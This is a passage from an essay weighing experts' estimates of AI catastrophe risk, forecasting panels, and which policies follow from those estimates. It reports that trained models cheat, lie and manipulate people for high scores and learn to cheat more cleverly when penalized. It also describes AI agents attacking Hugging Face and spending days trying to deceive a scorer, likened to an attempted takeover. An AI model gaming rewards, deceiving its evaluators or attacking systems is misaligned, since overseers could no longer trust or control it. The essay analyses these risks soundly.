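A pessimist who puts 80% on each has a total of 51%. In this invented example, his total is fifty times hers, although none of his answers is more than four times hers.

The optimists expect each generation of AI to help control the next. Hubinger, in saying that there is no plan, directly denies that anyone has shown this will work for superintelligence. Christiano's reasons are mostly about current training methods, which he thinks produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial.

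None of this requires the evolution analogy or a count of possible goals. Christiano's worry is closer to Turner's about agents trained by results, and the two may differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the rejected reasoning, because they argue that training will produce alien preferences almost regardless of what developers do. A reader who drops both arguments should therefore lose more confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty than in Christiano's roughly even odds.

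Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence, and it doesn't show which is right. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An optimist could reply that these two missing traits are what make a takeover dangerous. Christiano presumably expects more capable agents with longer tasks to develop both.

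People disagree just as sharply about how fast AI will improve. Belrose has called a very sudden jump in ability "absurdly unlikely". Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research, and then perhaps billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his forecasts. He doesn't think anybody knows whether self-improvement will stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

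The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some idea of how much of the disagreement the speed of AI progress could explain. The median expert puts the chance of the mass-death catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. That difference is substantial, but disagreeing about speed alone would probably not put two people as far apart as Belrose and Christiano.

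The last judgement is whether people will correct mistakes in time. Hubinger agrees with the optimists that present models carry little risk, so both sides expect some period in which errors are survivable. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. One early sign of this came in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, though only after Anthropic had released them. Christiano sees meaningful risk even within the next 6 to 12 months, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports him using similar words in September. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass could come too late.

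The three judgements also affect one another. Faster progress leaves less time to test methods of control on each generation of AI and to repair a failure. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will improve slowly should therefore lower all three numbers. This is one reason a single piece of news about automated research can change a person's p(doom) so much.

### What outsiders estimate

People who work on AI safety may have chosen the field because they were already worried, and people who build AI companies have their own reasons not to worry, so estimates from people outside both groups are also worth considering.

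The AI forecasters that Harford describes give AI less than a 5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2050, and they put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 8.5%. If both figures are right, AI could account for more than half of the total. The median human expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

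It isn't clear how far to trust AI forecasters on this subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But tests about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Most questions that matter here are conditional, and nobody can check an answer about 2050 yet.

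Another outside estimate is less alarming than it sounds because it defines catastrophe broadly. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost over $100 billion or did civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a series of cyberattacks could qualify on cost alone.

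In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers tries to reason the question through from the beginning. He explains that climate change had always worried him more, and that he had partly avoided the subject of AI because of what it might oblige him to do. He took it up when another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new AI safety institute, so he isn't a complete outsider.

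Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds people's first objections, the next holds the standard replies, the next the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own arguments came from the bottom layer. In January 2025, he mainly argued to Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. A fair reply is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to deceive a scorer, and people could see that they were pursuing something without first deciding whether they wanted it.

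He writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. His essay is still useful because he began as a sceptic with the training to spot a bad argument and came to think that his own quick objections had answers. The same test applies to the pessimists' arguments, which may also have answers. The counting argument looked strong to many people until Belrose and Pope objected to it, and Hubinger has replied to them with an argument about parameters.

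### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many critics think it is a mistake to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a stated probability implies expertise. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic gives 10%, most people assume that he has an established method for calculating it, but no AI has ever caused an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk makes the same complaint about surveys, since an average of baseless estimates is also baseless. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

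Attempts to find a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, haven't helped much. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone* started from how long mammal species usually last, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. But none of those species tried to build something more intelligent than itself. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses comparisons that fit AI more closely. One set treats humans as the newly superintelligent species and measures the effect on other species, for example through the share of land that people use and the decline of wild animals. The results range from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%, so the choice of average changes the estimate about 400-fold.

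Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast no probability for misuse or misalignment, add a political objection in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those people, and that it can't do so with a number that reasonable people are free to reject. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

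Among the pessimists, Christiano concedes that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could show whether the probability of a takeover is 10% or 50%, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. Hinton calls estimates like his a gut feeling.

The objection also applies to low numbers. If Hubinger's 10% has nothing to support it, Belrose and Pope's 1% lacks that kind of support too, and a government that does nothing because the risk is "only" 1% is also relying on a guess. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that these predictions are guesses, and she has written that they are all over the place because "we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but if we were completely clueless, we couldn't judge which figures were closer.

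Decisions also imply a probability, even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost the equivalent of 0.2% of everything humanity stands to lose. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.4%, since halving it would then reduce it by more than 0.2 percentage points. A government that understands this and still refuses is acting as though the risk were below 0.4%, and it may have no better grounds for that estimate than Hubinger has for his.

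This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify publishing 10% rather than 7%, because a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone's estimate is on. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's political point. A minister may have to act on an uncertain judgement, but she still owes the public reasons they can examine, such as the results of experiments or the record of an attack, and a probability can't replace those reasons.

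Harford's more practical worry is that people exchange numbers instead of thinking about what might happen. He retells the story of a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but forgot to ask what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast would have been useless, because the company made mainframes and the demand was for laptops and games consoles. An estimate of p(doom) that doesn't distinguish a rogue AI from a tyrant's obedient one has the same fault, since the two dangers need different preventive measures.

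### Where both sides support the same policies

With the threshold at 0.4%, the safety measure is worth having on Belrose and Pope's estimate as well as on Hubinger's and Christiano's, so the gap between the estimates doesn't change the decision. One of Hanania's readers similarly said that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17% chance.

Suppose a long ban on advanced AI would remove 80% of the risk, but its harms would equal 10% of what is at stake. Those harms are the cures and wealth that people would never get and the danger of giving somebody the power to enforce the ban. The ban would be worth having only if the risk were above 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. Belrose and Pope's estimates are too low to justify it, Christiano's 50% is high enough, and Hinton's 10–20% range includes the threshold. The 10% figure for harms is invented, and Belrose would put it much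 higher because she thinks enforcing a ban could lead to permanent tyranny.

Gowers mentions a calculation that if mathematicians can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This works only if the cut is 0.1 percentage points, and how plausible such a cut is depends on the starting estimate. For someone who starts from 50%, it means removing one five-hundredth of the risk, which a small institute might conceivably manage, but someone who starts from 1% would have to believe that the institute could remove a tenth.

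People who agree on little else support the less demanding measures. Turner wants developers to keep testing their models for scheming, even the kinds he thinks are unlikely to scheme. Pope would accept regulation of narrow, objectively measurable safety problems. Christiano's proposals begin with transparency and shared safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger defences for computers and infrastructure, which would hinder both terrorists and rogue AIs, and they have announced an essay in favour of a "big tent" safety movement.

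These writers disagree, however, about whether and how much to slow AI development. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and institutions to stop later if they need to. Greenblatt would like a delay of one to three years at the critical moment. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Belrose thinks a pause would probably backfire, and Barnett argues against pushing for more regulation now because he expects society to respond strongly anyway.

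Barnett's expectation is a problem for anyone who cites a low forecast as a reason to do nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasts must already assume that governments will step in. A forecaster who gives 1% because she expects strict rules might give 5% without them, so a politician who cites her 1% to argue against those rules would be opposing what the low forecast depends on.
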